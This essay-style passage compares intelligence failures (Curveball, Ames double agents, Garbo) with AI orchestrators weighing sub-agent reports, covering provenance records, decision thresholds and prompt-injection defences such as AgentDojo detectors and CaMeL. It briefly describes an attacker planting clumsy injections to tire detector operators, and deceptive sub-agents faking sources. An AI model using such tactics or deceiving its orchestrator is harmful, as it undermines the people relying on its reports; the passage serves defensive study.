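Inspector helped greatly against attacks through tools, made almost no difference to three other kinds of attack, and made the mathematics results much worse. Whether the agents were arranged as a tree or a star, Inspector again made tool attacks succeed less often and attacks on mathematics succeed more often. A tool attack may be easier for a reviewer to notice because it often involves a request unrelated to the user's task. A wrong step in a calculation looks much like a right one, so the reviewer may accept it and pass the error on.

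PropGuard, which traces the contamination through the agents' full records and reruns the later steps, did better in all five tests. Depending on what it finds at the source, it may suppress a planted instruction, clean a memory entry, or have the agent repeat a tool call or write its answer again. The results show that adding a reviewer is not enough by itself, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from reading the original records and how much from the rerun, because the system combines all this with special training.

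Verification can also be slow. In the TrustFork runs, a check before each change more than doubled the average task time. That is another reason to save the fullest checks for reports that could do serious harm. For the proposed restore, the orchestrator could ask a verifier whether the live records are sound, give it read-only access to the database, and withhold the first sub-agent's report so that the verifier doesn't start from that report's conclusion. The verifier has to open the files itself, because if it asks the database sub-agent to send the relevant records, the check still depends on the agent being checked.

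## How doubts are lost as reports are passed on

Checking a claim often shows that it is likely but not certain. If the next reader isn't told about the remaining doubt, they will be more confident than the person who checked the claim. After a few such steps, people can come to accept a guess as fact.

### Four steps at 80%

People tend to treat a report as certain once they have accepted it, which Heuer calls a "best guess" strategy. This makes them overconfident, especially when a conclusion depends on several judgments in a row.

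Suppose the advice to restore the database is right only if four things are true: the log is genuine, the errors in it come from the order database, those errors mean damaged records rather than a slow disk, and the backup is sound. If each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

If a different sub-agent makes each judgment, this figure can get lost. One reports that the log is genuine. The next accepts that and reports that the errors come from the order database, and later sub-agents build on those reports in the same way. The last one reports 80% confidence because it received the earlier judgments as facts. The orchestrator then sees 80% where it should see 41%, although no sub-agent has lied or done its own work badly. For the whole chain to reach 80%, each step would have to be almost 95% reliable.

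The multiplication applies only when every step is necessary. For example, if another sub-agent has found damaged records in the live files, a restore may be needed even if the log is forged.

Yes-or-no judgments also discard doubts that are too weak to matter on their own. If a sub-agent estimates a 25% chance of forgery but reports only "genuine", the next one can't combine that doubt with its own. SOE lost its doubts about captured radio operators in much the same way, by explaining each missing security check separately.

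### How "cannot confirm" became "we know"

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. No such factories existed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 official report to the US president, traced the claim almost entirely to an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

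This was one man's fabrication, not a military deception. The CIA hypothesised that he wanted permanent asylum, and its investigators found no evidence that any organisation had directed him.

Curveball spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) identifies as Germany's BND. The service would not let the Americans question him, and claimed that he would refuse to speak to them. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to validate him, because it considered itself a "conduit" and thought that validating sources was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge from the reports only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, not whether he had seen what he described.

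American statements about Iraq's biological weapons became firmer over the next two years.

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | A single source "suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |

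The Pentagon distributed the last of Curveball's reports in September 2001, so the firmer language after that was not based on new reports from him.

Some of the doubt disappeared because of word choice. The October 2002 estimate, which set out the agencies' joint view, described Curveball as a defector they considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a reader outside the agencies would have thought they trusted the man himself.

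The estimate also attributed its claim about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports, and three other people had supplied one each. One of those three later took back his story. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged another, who was connected with the exiled Iraqi National Congress, to be a fabricator. The WMD Commission said the president's daily briefings had a similar effect, because a steady run of short articles on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

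### Where the doubts about Curveball stopped

The first warning came in May 2000, when an American officer met Curveball for a medical test. Curveball seemed to have a hangover, and he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route he said the mobile factories used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone viewing the images.

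That autumn a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this if anyone asked officially. The division chief passed the warning to three offices but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other sources supported the claim.

On 19 December one of his officers argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball, while a weapons analyst argued that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate. The executive assistant who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case. He wrote in his summary that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and mentioned only further down that the service handling Curveball might be lowering its own assessment.

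The WMD Commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command. Witnesses disagreed about how far up the criticism went. A CIA division chief said he warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and later mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, on the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations. McLaughlin did not remember a warning, and Tenet said they had not discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, and he used Curveball's claim in his speech on 5 February 2003.

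Powell was relying on Curveball without knowing about the doubts, and the division chief, who knew about them, didn't know how much depended on Curveball. A list showing which source supported each claim in the speech, with any warnings attached, could have filled both gaps in knowledge.

The warning might not have changed the agencies' conclusion. The commission put most of the blame on their strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons, which made Curveball's story seem sufficient. But Powell and his staff spent several days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, so he at least would have had a reason to use the warning.

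### The reports from agents under Soviet control

The CIA had withheld warnings from its readers before. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, revealed the identities of many of the agency's Soviet agents. Soviet and later Russian intelligence could then send selected material to the United States through agents it controlled. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995), then the agency's director, admitted that the CIA had not told its readers when some of its most sensitive reports came from agents it knew or suspected Moscow controlled.

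The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) adds that the CIA had suspicions as early as 1986 and that controlled information reached President Bush and President-elect Clinton. The CIA's operations directorate had "either failed to inform or misinformed" the people who used the reports.

Neither official account gives the number of reports involved. The Spokesman-Review reported that Deutch later cited 35 reports from double agents without proper disclosure. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* gives the same figure and adds 60 reports from suspected double agents, for a total of 95.

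CIA rules allowed officers to send out reports from double agents if they labelled them clearly. The label mattered because such a report could be true, as many of the messages from MI5's double agents were. With the label, a reader would have known that an opponent might have chosen the facts, and could have asked why Moscow wanted him to have them. Time's *The CIA* quotes Deutch as calling the missing warnings "an inexcusable lapse in elementary intelligence practice". He set up an independent review of sensitive reports, under the National Intelligence Council, to tell readers more about the sources.

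The damage seems to have been limited. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense Departments concluded that the reports played no significant role in any policy, doctrinal or budgetary decision. Deutch said the effect on some programmes was measurable, "but only on the margin". However, the departments were judging their own decisions, and people do not always know what has influenced them.

### How AI agents lose information

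AI agents can damage information even when they have no reason to hide it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with edits that a model could reverse. In one task, a model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. It then had to merge them back into one file in date order in a new session, which a perfect model would do without changing anything from the original.

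The researchers ran ten such pairs of edits in a row, each starting from the previous pair's output. This resembles a line of sub-agents passing on a file, because no session had access to the original. The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. For five of the models, the table shows how closely the documents matched the originals on a scale from 0 to 100.

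| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about half. Results after two edits were a poor guide to results after twenty. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost level after two but 16 points apart after twenty. Losses also depended on the kind of document, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss.

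The four models that Laban and colleagues gave tools for reading and writing files and running code did worse by an average of six points, though the tools were basic and a better system might do more with them. The damage was also hard to detect by reading. The researchers wrote a separate program for each field to compare the documents' contents, because general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in their scores. An orchestrator should therefore not put much trust in a model's judgment that two versions of a file are equivalent.

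These results are for edits rather than summaries, and stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table. Losing the word "probably" is also a smaller change than losing an entry from a set of accounts. A closer test would start with a claim that is 60% likely, have several agents summarise it in turn, and check what probability the last one reports.

An agent can also leave its doubts out of the first report. If a sub-agent guesses at a cause and reports the guess as a finding, the next agent receives no stated doubt to pass on.

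### Why impressions outlast their evidence

Even when a warning arrives, it may come after the reader has formed an opinion. In the suicide-note experiment described earlier (Ross et al., 1975), participants kept believing their scores after learning that the experimenters had invented them. People who had only watched also kept believing the scores, which suggests that wounded pride was not the main cause.

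Heuer's explanation, which he calls somewhat speculative, is that people who receive evidence think of causes that would account for it, and those causes still seem plausible after the evidence is discredited. Suppose an orchestrator reads a log showing database errors at 1:30 and decides that a failing disk has been damaging records. If the log turns out to be forged, a failing disk will still seem like a good explanation for a slow server.

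An intelligence officer who learns that the enemy controls one of his agents can easily keep the opinion he formed from that agent's reports. He can argue that the information was true anyway, or he can doubt the report that exposed the agent. In the second case, he uses what the agent told him to reject the evidence against the agent.

The CIA was slow to stop trusting Curveball too. In the spring of 2003, coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq, and the CIA assessed in May that they were probably mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and identified parts like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

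By the end of October the analysts investigating in Iraq had decided his reporting was "all false". Relatives and travel records showed he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers at a weapons site. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

Psychology was only part of the reason for the delay. The CIA's inspector general found that senior managers wanted the investigation in Iraq to finish first, that the agency was still trying to gain access to Curveball, and that its analysts disagreed. Analysts also said that managers worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and to the rest of the government.

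### Withdrawing a source and what depends on it

The case of the Iraqi National Congress source shows that a warning about a source may not stop people from using his reports. The Pentagon's human intelligence service warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator. But it did not withdraw his report on mobile laboratories or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that the report came from him. By July the report was appearing in finished intelligence again, and it was later used in the October estimate and Powell's speech.

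An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but he said nothing because he did not know that the material came from that source. In 2005 the intelligence agencies still had no electronic system for tracing which papers and briefings had used a given source.

Withdrawing a report therefore also means rechecking every conclusion that depended on it. In the earlier example, one sub-agent read the log, another examined the database files, and their agreement put the probability that a restore was needed at 64%, or odds of 16 to 9. If the log turns out to be false, the orchestrator should divide those odds by the factor of 4 that the first sub-agent's recommendation contributed, which leaves odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. It should not conclude that the database is healthy, because a worthless report is not evidence either way.

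The other recommendation may also need reconsidering. If the second sub-agent had read the first one's report, it may have searched for damage where the log recorded it, and its result should then count for less than the full factor of 4.

The orchestrator also has to reconsider work it skipped. It may have cancelled a network test because the log seemed to make the test unnecessary. Removing the log from the evidence won't restart the test unless there is a record of why the orchestrator cancelled it.

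### A record that travels with the claim

Provenance records can preserve these connections. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents later in a chain often don't know what earlier agents knew, including which security checks the earlier agents made. A record for the claim in the server example, using the four 80% judgments from earlier, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Records in the order database are damaged |
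| Evidence | Errors in the server log from 1:30 a.m.; live database files not opened |
| Source | Database sub-agent, from one log stored on the failed server |
| Confidence | 51% that records are damaged; 41% that they are damaged and the backup is sound |
| Changes made | 3:10 a.m.: orchestrator shortened the report and kept both probabilities |
| Dependent conclusions | Restore from backup; cancel the network test |

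The confidence entry shows what each number refers to, which the word "credible" did not do for Curveball. It also keeps the 51% chance of damage separate from the 41% chance that a restore is the right response. Like the separate grades for a source and its report, this stops readers from mistaking confidence in one thing for confidence in another.

The entry for changes lets a reader compare a summary with the original wording. If someone later replaces "51% likely" with "confirmed", the record should cite the new evidence that justified the change. If it cites none, the claim may have become firmer only because it was repeated.

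When the log proves false, the harness can search for every record that cites it, mark those claims as unsupported, and use the last field to find the restore and the cancelled test. It should suspend the restore until the orchestrator has reassessed the evidence. As with the record of opened files, the harness should fill in the sources and times itself, so that a deceptive sub-agent can't cite a reliable log it never opened.

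Even an accurate record has limits. The probabilities may be poor guesses, and they look more precise than they are. The false log may also have influenced conclusions that the orchestrator didn't list. For an important decision, it is therefore safer to give the remaining evidence to a copy of the orchestrator that has never read the log.

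## The cost of rejecting true reports

A receiver who looks hard for deception will sometimes reject a true report. Armies have done this even when the report was the enemy's own plan. Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained detailed documents about the other's plans. The receivers believed all five sets that were planted and rejected four of the five that were genuine.

### Ten sets of documents

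| Case | Who obtained the documents | Documents | Whaley's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Battle of Gaza, 1917 | Turks and Germans | False | Believed |
| St. Mihiel, 1918 | Germans | False | Believed |
| Alam el Halfa, 1942 | Germans | False | Believed |
| Sicily, 1943 (Mincemeat) | Germans | False | Believed |
| Nazi "redoubt" in Bavaria, 1945 | Allies | False | Believed |
| Warsaw, 1920 | Soviets | Genuine | Rejected |
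| Belgium, 1940 | Belgians | Genuine | Rejected |
| France, 1940 | French | Genuine | Rejected |
| Invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941 | Soviets | Genuine | Rejected |
| German summer offensive, 1942 | Soviets | Genuine | Accepted |

A plausible reason for this pattern is that a forger writes for the enemy and leaves out whatever the enemy would find hard to believe, while a staff officer drafting a real plan has no reason to do so.

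Ten cases can't prove much, though. Victims believed six of the ten sets. If they had picked those six at random, the chance of including all five forgeries would have been about 2.4%. But Belgium and France are one case, because both depend on the same aircraft accident. Counting them once raises the chance to 4.8%. If the Belgians and French accepted the documents, as some of the evidence suggests, it rises to 17%.

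The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Whaley collected battles that involved surprise or deception. An army that captures a genuine plan, believes it and prepares for the attack may not be surprised, so the collection will tend to miss such cases. Before Midway, American codebreakers read Admiral Yamamoto's detailed orders, and Nimitz trusted them. Whaley describes this but doesn't include it in the ten, presumably because the orders came by radio.

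The verdicts also simplify what happened. In June 1942 the Soviets captured the plan for the opening German drive on Voronezh, and Whaley credits it with helping their armies withdraw in time. Yet in November Stalin was still saying that the Germans had meant their southern offensive to draw Soviet reserves away from Moscow.

### The plans that landed in Belgium

On 10 January 1940 Major Helmut Reinberger, a German paratroop officer, was flying to Cologne with secret orders for the invasion of the Low Countries, although he was forbidden to carry them by air. His pilot got lost, stopped the engine by mistake and landed beside the Meuse in Belgium. Reinberger tried twice to burn the papers, but the Belgians saved enough to learn the outline of the attack. They went on alert and told the British and French.

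Historians disagree about how the Belgians judged the papers. Whaley writes in one place that the Belgians agreed with the British and French that the papers were a plant, and in another that the Allies came to accept them over the following weeks. According to HistoryNet, Belgian intelligence soon confirmed that the papers were genuine. "Rejected" therefore poorly describes at least the later view.

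By then the papers were going out of date. On 17 February Hitler adopted a different plan, which sent 44 divisions through the Ardennes forest. The French thought German tanks could not get through the forest and held that 95-mile sector with 12 mediocre divisions. Whaley says the captured papers had confirmed the French in their existing strategy, and HistoryNet criticizes their high command for not adapting its plans after the incident. Whaley thinks the accident influenced Hitler's change of plan, but Fandom's *Mechelen Incident* notes that others dispute this.

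The Allies had asked whether the documents were genuine. By May they needed to know whether the Germans still intended to follow them, which they could not have learned by examining the paper or the signatures.

### The map at Alam el Halfa

In August 1942 the British expected Rommel to attack around the southern end of their line in Egypt. Brigadier Francis de Guingand, Montgomery's chief of staff, arranged for the Germans to find a false "going map", a map of how easily vehicles could cross each stretch of desert. He hoped it would lead Rommel's tanks into soft sand. The tanks did bog down, and the British drove them back.

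It is less clear that the map sent them there. Basil Liddell Hart and the British official historians doubted that it had much effect. Whaley objects that they didn't examine all the German evidence, and cites three German officers who said the map had influenced Rommel. Two of them, Fritz Bayerlein and F. W. von Mellenthin, were on Rommel's staff. The third, General von Thoma, reached Africa about three weeks after the battle began, so he can only have heard about the map from others. Rommel was short of fuel and had lost hours in British minefields, which gave him other reasons to take a shorter route.

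If the map did work, the Germans made the opposite mistake to the one Whaley attributes to the Belgians. They could have tested the map by sending a patrol to drive over the sand, which would have been easier than testing a plan of attack.

### Why being on guard can make things worse

Heuer thinks alertness to deception helps an analyst who has never considered the possibility, since it may lead him to evidence he had overlooked. Beyond that point, he argues, more alertness often makes an analyst doubt all the evidence, so he relies more on what he already believed.

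Suppose the orchestrator in the server example thinks there is a 10% chance that the database is damaged. A sub-agent then reports damage, which it would do 80% of the time if the damage were real and 4% of the time if it weren't. The report is therefore 20 times as likely if the damage is real, and it raises the probability of damage to 69%. But if the orchestrator assumes that 30% of all reports are worthless and would announce damage half the time whether or not it was real, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 4, and the probability reaches only 31%. That is correct if 30% of reports really are worthless, but if only 1% are, the probability should be about two-thirds, and the orchestrator has discounted a report that was probably true.

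Doubt also tends to be selective. Heuer expects a suspicious analyst to direct it at whatever doesn't fit his preconceptions. Suppose two reports favour a software fault and two favour database damage, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, so that together they cancel out. If the orchestrator expects a software fault and rejects the two reports that disagree, which it may regard as being careful, an even chance of a software fault becomes 94%.

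Heuer gives a political example. In November 1977 President Sadat announced that he intended to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the announcement was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an Egyptian attack. Sadat went, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

According to Heuer, deception is also an attractive explanation because it explains accidents and blunders as parts of a plan. Analysts remember famous deceptions far more easily than the many times when nobody was deceiving them, so they may overestimate how common deception is. He adds that analysts also face pressure to discount deception, because taking it seriously may leave them with no usable evidence.

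### Suspicion that no evidence could remove

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence had five exceptionally well-placed British sources, all former Cambridge students: Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin's *The Sword and the Shield* (1999) describes how Moscow came to distrust the five. Its analysts could not understand why Britain had let men with communist pasts into secret work, or how the men could remove so many documents safely. The analysts also expected Philby to name British agents in the Soviet Union. When he reported that there were none, they took this as a sign that he was protecting British agents.

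In October 1943 Moscow told its London office that the Cambridge Five were double agents. It sent an eight-man team to follow them to their British controllers, but they had none. Good reports could not clear the five, because Moscow took them as a sign of how much the British would give away to maintain the deception. Moscow began to change its mind in 1944, when documents from Philby matched material it had obtained from other sources. These matches could settle the question because Philby didn't control the other sources.

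The CIA had a similar problem with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, so anyone who contradicted Golitsyn seemed to prove him right. Nosenko said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, which some officers thought was what Moscow would want the Americans to hear. He had also lied about his rank, and they counted that against him. He gave leads to Soviet spies and to microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, but his critics dismissed these as secrets the KGB could give up without much harm.

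The CIA held Nosenko in solitary confinement for more than three years. An internal review cleared him in 1968, and the agency later employed him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, one of the officers who handled his case, continued to argue that he was a plant. Bagley may have been right about some of the oddities in Nosenko's story, since a genuine defector can lie too. But once Nosenko's critics counted his false statements as lies and his true ones as bait, nothing he said could clear him.

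An orchestrator that writes down what would refute its guesses should also write down what would clear a sub-agent it suspects. If no result would clear the sub-agent, further questions waste time.

### False alerts before an attack

Repeated false alarms can also lead people to ignore true reports, even when they don't suspect deception. The 1980 study *Deception Maxims* found that attacks achieved surprise 92% of the time when they followed false alerts and 67% of the time when they did not.

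The alerts may have made the defenders complacent, but the figures would look the same if false alerts were more common where attackers also used other deceptions. In the same database, surprise followed 94% of deceptions. Suppose it followed half of the attacks without deception, and that alerts had no effect. The study's percentages would still appear if 95% of the attacks with false alerts involved deception, compared with 39% of the others. A long build-up could also cause both the alerts and the surprise, by giving the attacker time to prepare. Historians trying to explain a surprise are also more likely to look for earlier false alarms.

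A false alert may also come from a true report. Whaley lists 18 successive dates set for the German attack in the west, from September 1939 to May 1940. The Allies or the neutral countries went on alert for three of those dates before the last one. Hitler had in fact chosen them, but then postponed the attack. After the January crash, according to Fandom, the crisis eased fairly quickly once the dates in the captured plans had passed. The Dutch ignored their military attaché in Berlin, Major Gijsbertus Sas, when he reported on 9 May that the attack would come the next day.

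The defenders had some reason to discount new warnings, since most of the dates in earlier ones had passed without an attack. But a postponed attack is weak evidence that the source was wrong. An orchestrator that tracks each sub-agent's reliability should therefore distinguish false reports from those that were true when sent but later became outdated.

An attacker can also exploit the effect. Heuer suggests provoking an enemy's watch office into several alerts when no attack is coming, so that its staff are more sceptical of the real one. Someone attacking an AI system could plant a series of clumsy injections, let the detector catch them, and wait for a tired technician to start dismissing its warnings.

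### When most alarms are false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of reports are false, and a detector flags 95% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 reports:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| True reports | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All reports | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

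Only 95 of the 590 flagged reports (16%) are false. An orchestrator that discards every flagged report will lose about five true reports for each false one it stops.

Catching more false reports would hardly change this. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 17% of flagged reports would be false. Cutting the original detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 66%. The share also depends on how often attackers send false reports. If 20% of reports were false, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be correct, so a setting that works well during an attack may produce mostly false alarms at other times.

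False alarms also add up over a long task. If a task uses 20 true reports, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A system that stops work at every alarm would interrupt most such tasks.

A flag is still a good reason to check a report again. If a second detector with the same accuracy examines the 590 flagged reports, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 78% of the reports that both flag will be false. The second detector needs different evidence for its mistakes to be independent.

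### What AI defences cost

Experiments have directly measured what AI agents lose by rejecting true reports. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents office, travel and banking tasks, and in some runs hid instructions in the material they had to read. One defence scanned that material and stopped the agent if it detected hidden instructions. Another had the model choose the software tools it needed before reading any untrusted material, and blocked the rest. The results are for agents running on GPT-4o.

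| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 58% |
| Injection detector | 41% | 8% |
| Choosing tools first | 73% | 7% |

The detector stopped most attacks, but its false alarms reduced the work the agents finished by more than a third. Choosing tools first gave about the same protection without that reduction, because it limited what an agent could do and didn't require anyone to judge whether a text was suspicious. Choosing tools first fails when a task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, and newer detectors may raise fewer false alarms.

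CaMeL, a stricter design from 2025, keeps untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as much text. The TrustFork runs showed that checks also take time.

Defences against faulty agents can leave a system worse off than having no defence. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, Challenger, Inspector and a third defence, AgentXposed, all backfired on mathematics questions. When agents worked in a chain, the share of these tasks that the system defended successfully fell from 75.0% with no defence to between 58.3% and 63.3%, depending on the defence used. The researchers also warn that cutting off or blocking suspected agents can disrupt honest collaboration. These tests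 all involved an attack, so they don't show how often the defences would interfere with agents when there was no attack.

The clearest evidence on general suspicion comes from the number game that Berdoz and colleagues ran. A warning about malicious agents that gave the groups nothing to check made entirely honest groups less likely to agree.

### Checking the reports that would change an action

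An orchestrator can avoid much of this loss by asking what it would do differently if a report were false. If it would do the same thing either way, checking the report won't help with the present decision.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 reports would change what the orchestrator does next, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking those 20 would take one hour, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. Discarding whatever the detector flags would be quicker still, but on average it would throw out one of those 20 even if all were true, possibly the report that the database needs a restore.

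The 20 reports chosen for checking have to include reassuring ones. A report that the database is sound will stop a restore, and the orchestrator is less likely to question it if it already suspects a software fault. Choosing which reports to check by their consequences partly corrects the uneven doubt that Heuer describes, because the orchestrator then checks reports that fit its expectations as carefully as those that don't.

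The orchestrator can keep the report while it checks a proposed restore, and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the result. If the live records turn out to be damaged, it still has the report, which says when the errors began and which files they affected.

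## Deciding when to act on a report

An orchestrator is rarely certain about a report, and how much evidence it needs before acting depends on the action. A 60% chance that the database is damaged is too low to justify overwriting it, but high enough to justify loading the backup onto a spare machine.

### The probability an action needs

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if the report is true and a loss L if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. If the report has a probability p of being true, the average gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

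p > L / (L + B)

Suppose a restore is worth 10 if the database is damaged. If the database is sound, the restore destroys every order since the last backup, a loss of 90. The orchestrator should then restore only if it is more than 90% sure of the damage. Alternatively, it could freeze the live database and load the backup onto a spare machine, which destroys nothing. Suppose this is also worth 10 if the database is damaged, because it stops the damage from spreading, and is a loss of 2 if the database is sound. The orchestrator should then do it if it is more than about 17% sure of the damage.

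The sub-agent's recommendation put the probability at 31%, so the orchestrator should freeze the database but not overwrite it. The values are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't require exact ones. Halving the loss from a mistaken restore lowers the threshold for overwriting to 82%, and doubling the loss raises the threshold to 95%, both well above 31%.

The benefit of acting must include any harm that would come from doing nothing. If damage is spreading fast enough to make a prompt restore worth 30, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%.

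### What one more check is worth

Even a fairly accurate check may not be able to change a decision. Suppose an integrity check reports damage in 95% of the failures that need a restore and 5% of those that don't. If it reports damage, the probability that a restore is needed rises from 31% to 89%, still below the 90% required to act. The orchestrator would therefore hold off whatever the result.

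If the false-alarm rate is 1%, a report of damage raises the probability of damage to 98%, and the orchestrator can act. Restoring only when this check reports damage gains an average of 0.31 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.69 × 0.01 × 90, or about 2.3. The check is worth running if the loss from running it is less than that.

Waiting for the result may also have a cost, d, if the report is true. When the orchestrator is already sure enough to act, waiting for a perfect check is better only if

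(1 − p)L > pd

For the freeze, with p at 31% and L at 2, waiting makes sense only if the delay would reduce the benefit by less than 4.5. So the orchestrator should freeze a database that may be deteriorating quickly and check it afterwards. The probability is still too low to justify the full restore, so the orchestrator should wait for the check before restoring, as long as restoring later would still do some good.

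### Garbo's message of 9 June 1944

German commanders faced such a decision three days after the Normandy landings. On 8 June, according to the publisher Thames & Hudson, the high command authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and forces of the Fifteenth Army, which held the coast around Calais, to move to Normandy. Just after midnight, Garbo began transmitting a warning against sending them.

Garbo was on the air for 122 minutes, while SOE told its own agents in Europe to keep transmissions under five minutes. Coldspur quotes several historians who are astonished that no German questioned how he could transmit for so long. But David Kahn thought the apparent risk of capture impressed on the Germans how important the message was.

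Garbo's controllers in Madrid sent Berlin a one-paragraph version of his report. In *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*, Kelly reproduces the copy the British intercepted and says it was probably for General Alfred Jodl of the armed forces high command. In it, Garbo reported that he had consulted three of his agents, and that strong forces in the south-east and east of England had taken no part in the landings. He believed that Normandy was a "red herring" and that critical attacks would follow elsewhere, which "could well happen" at the Pas de Calais. Another contact had told him that England had held 75 divisions before the invasion.

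The main weakness of the report was that all its evidence came from the Allies. They had invented all four informants and chosen the targets of the air attacks around Calais, which Garbo also cited. His figure of 75 divisions would have looked right to German intelligence, whose own count that spring was 75 to 90, according to *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021). The paragraph kept the words "I believe" and "could well", so Berlin could see that Garbo was drawing an inference.

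According to Thames & Hudson, Garbo's report reached Hitler, and the high command halted the moves. MI5's *Agent GARBO* adds that Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to bring divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy, and that two armoured and 19 infantry divisions stayed near Calais throughout July and August. But German commanders had stopped expecting a second landing by late July, so Garbo's warning is a poor explanation for any divisions that remained after that.

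### How much Fortitude changed

The best evidence for a large effect is the order of events. The high command authorised a move, received a warning against it and then halted it. In its account of the war, MI5 says that four weeks after the landings it told Churchill the Germans had at one time intended to move certain divisions from the Pas de Calais. Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* quotes the historian Michael Howard, who called Fortitude "perhaps the most complex and successful deception operation" in history. The British official history says the divisions at Calais "really might have tipped the balance" if they had intervened in Normandy, but that doesn't show why they stayed at Calais.

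The Germans had other reasons to keep forces at the Pas de Calais. According to Podliska and colleagues, the high command had decided in 1943 that the Fifteenth Army's sector would be decisive, and Rundstedt expected the attack at the Pas de Calais. Rommel wanted the armoured divisions close to the beaches and Rundstedt wanted them farther back, so the high command divided them between the two. This slowed the German response even before Garbo sent his warning. Podliska and colleagues put most of the blame for the defeat on the naval and air commanders in the west, Krancke and Sperrle. Their study ends on D-Day, though, so it can't show what changed the high command's mind on 9 June.

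The Allies were also partly responsible for some of these other causes. Double agents had helped to inflate the count of Allied divisions that led Hitler to expect a diversionary attack before the main one. This makes it hard to separate the effect of Fortitude from what the Germans already believed.

The decision threshold helps explain how one doubtful report could matter. Suppose that losing Calais to a second landing would have been nine times as bad for Germany as reinforcing Normandy would have been good. The Germans should then have moved the divisions only if they were more than 90% sure that no second landing was coming. A chance of just over 10% would have been enough to keep the divisions in place, so Garbo didn't have to convince them that a landing was likely. If the high command had briefly put the chance below 10% on 8 June, a report that raised its estimate modestly could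 have reversed the order to move them. But if it had always thought a second landing fairly likely, most of the Fifteenth Army would have stayed at Calais even without Garbo.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the warning helped stop particular units on 9 June, but much weaker evidence that Fortitude alone held a whole army in place for weeks.

The Allies strengthened their position in Normandy every day that the Germans waited, though one more day may have seemed to matter little each time the Germans considered it. A decision to wait should come with a condition for ending it, such as a date or the result of a reconnaissance flight.

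### Fixing the plan before reading the evidence

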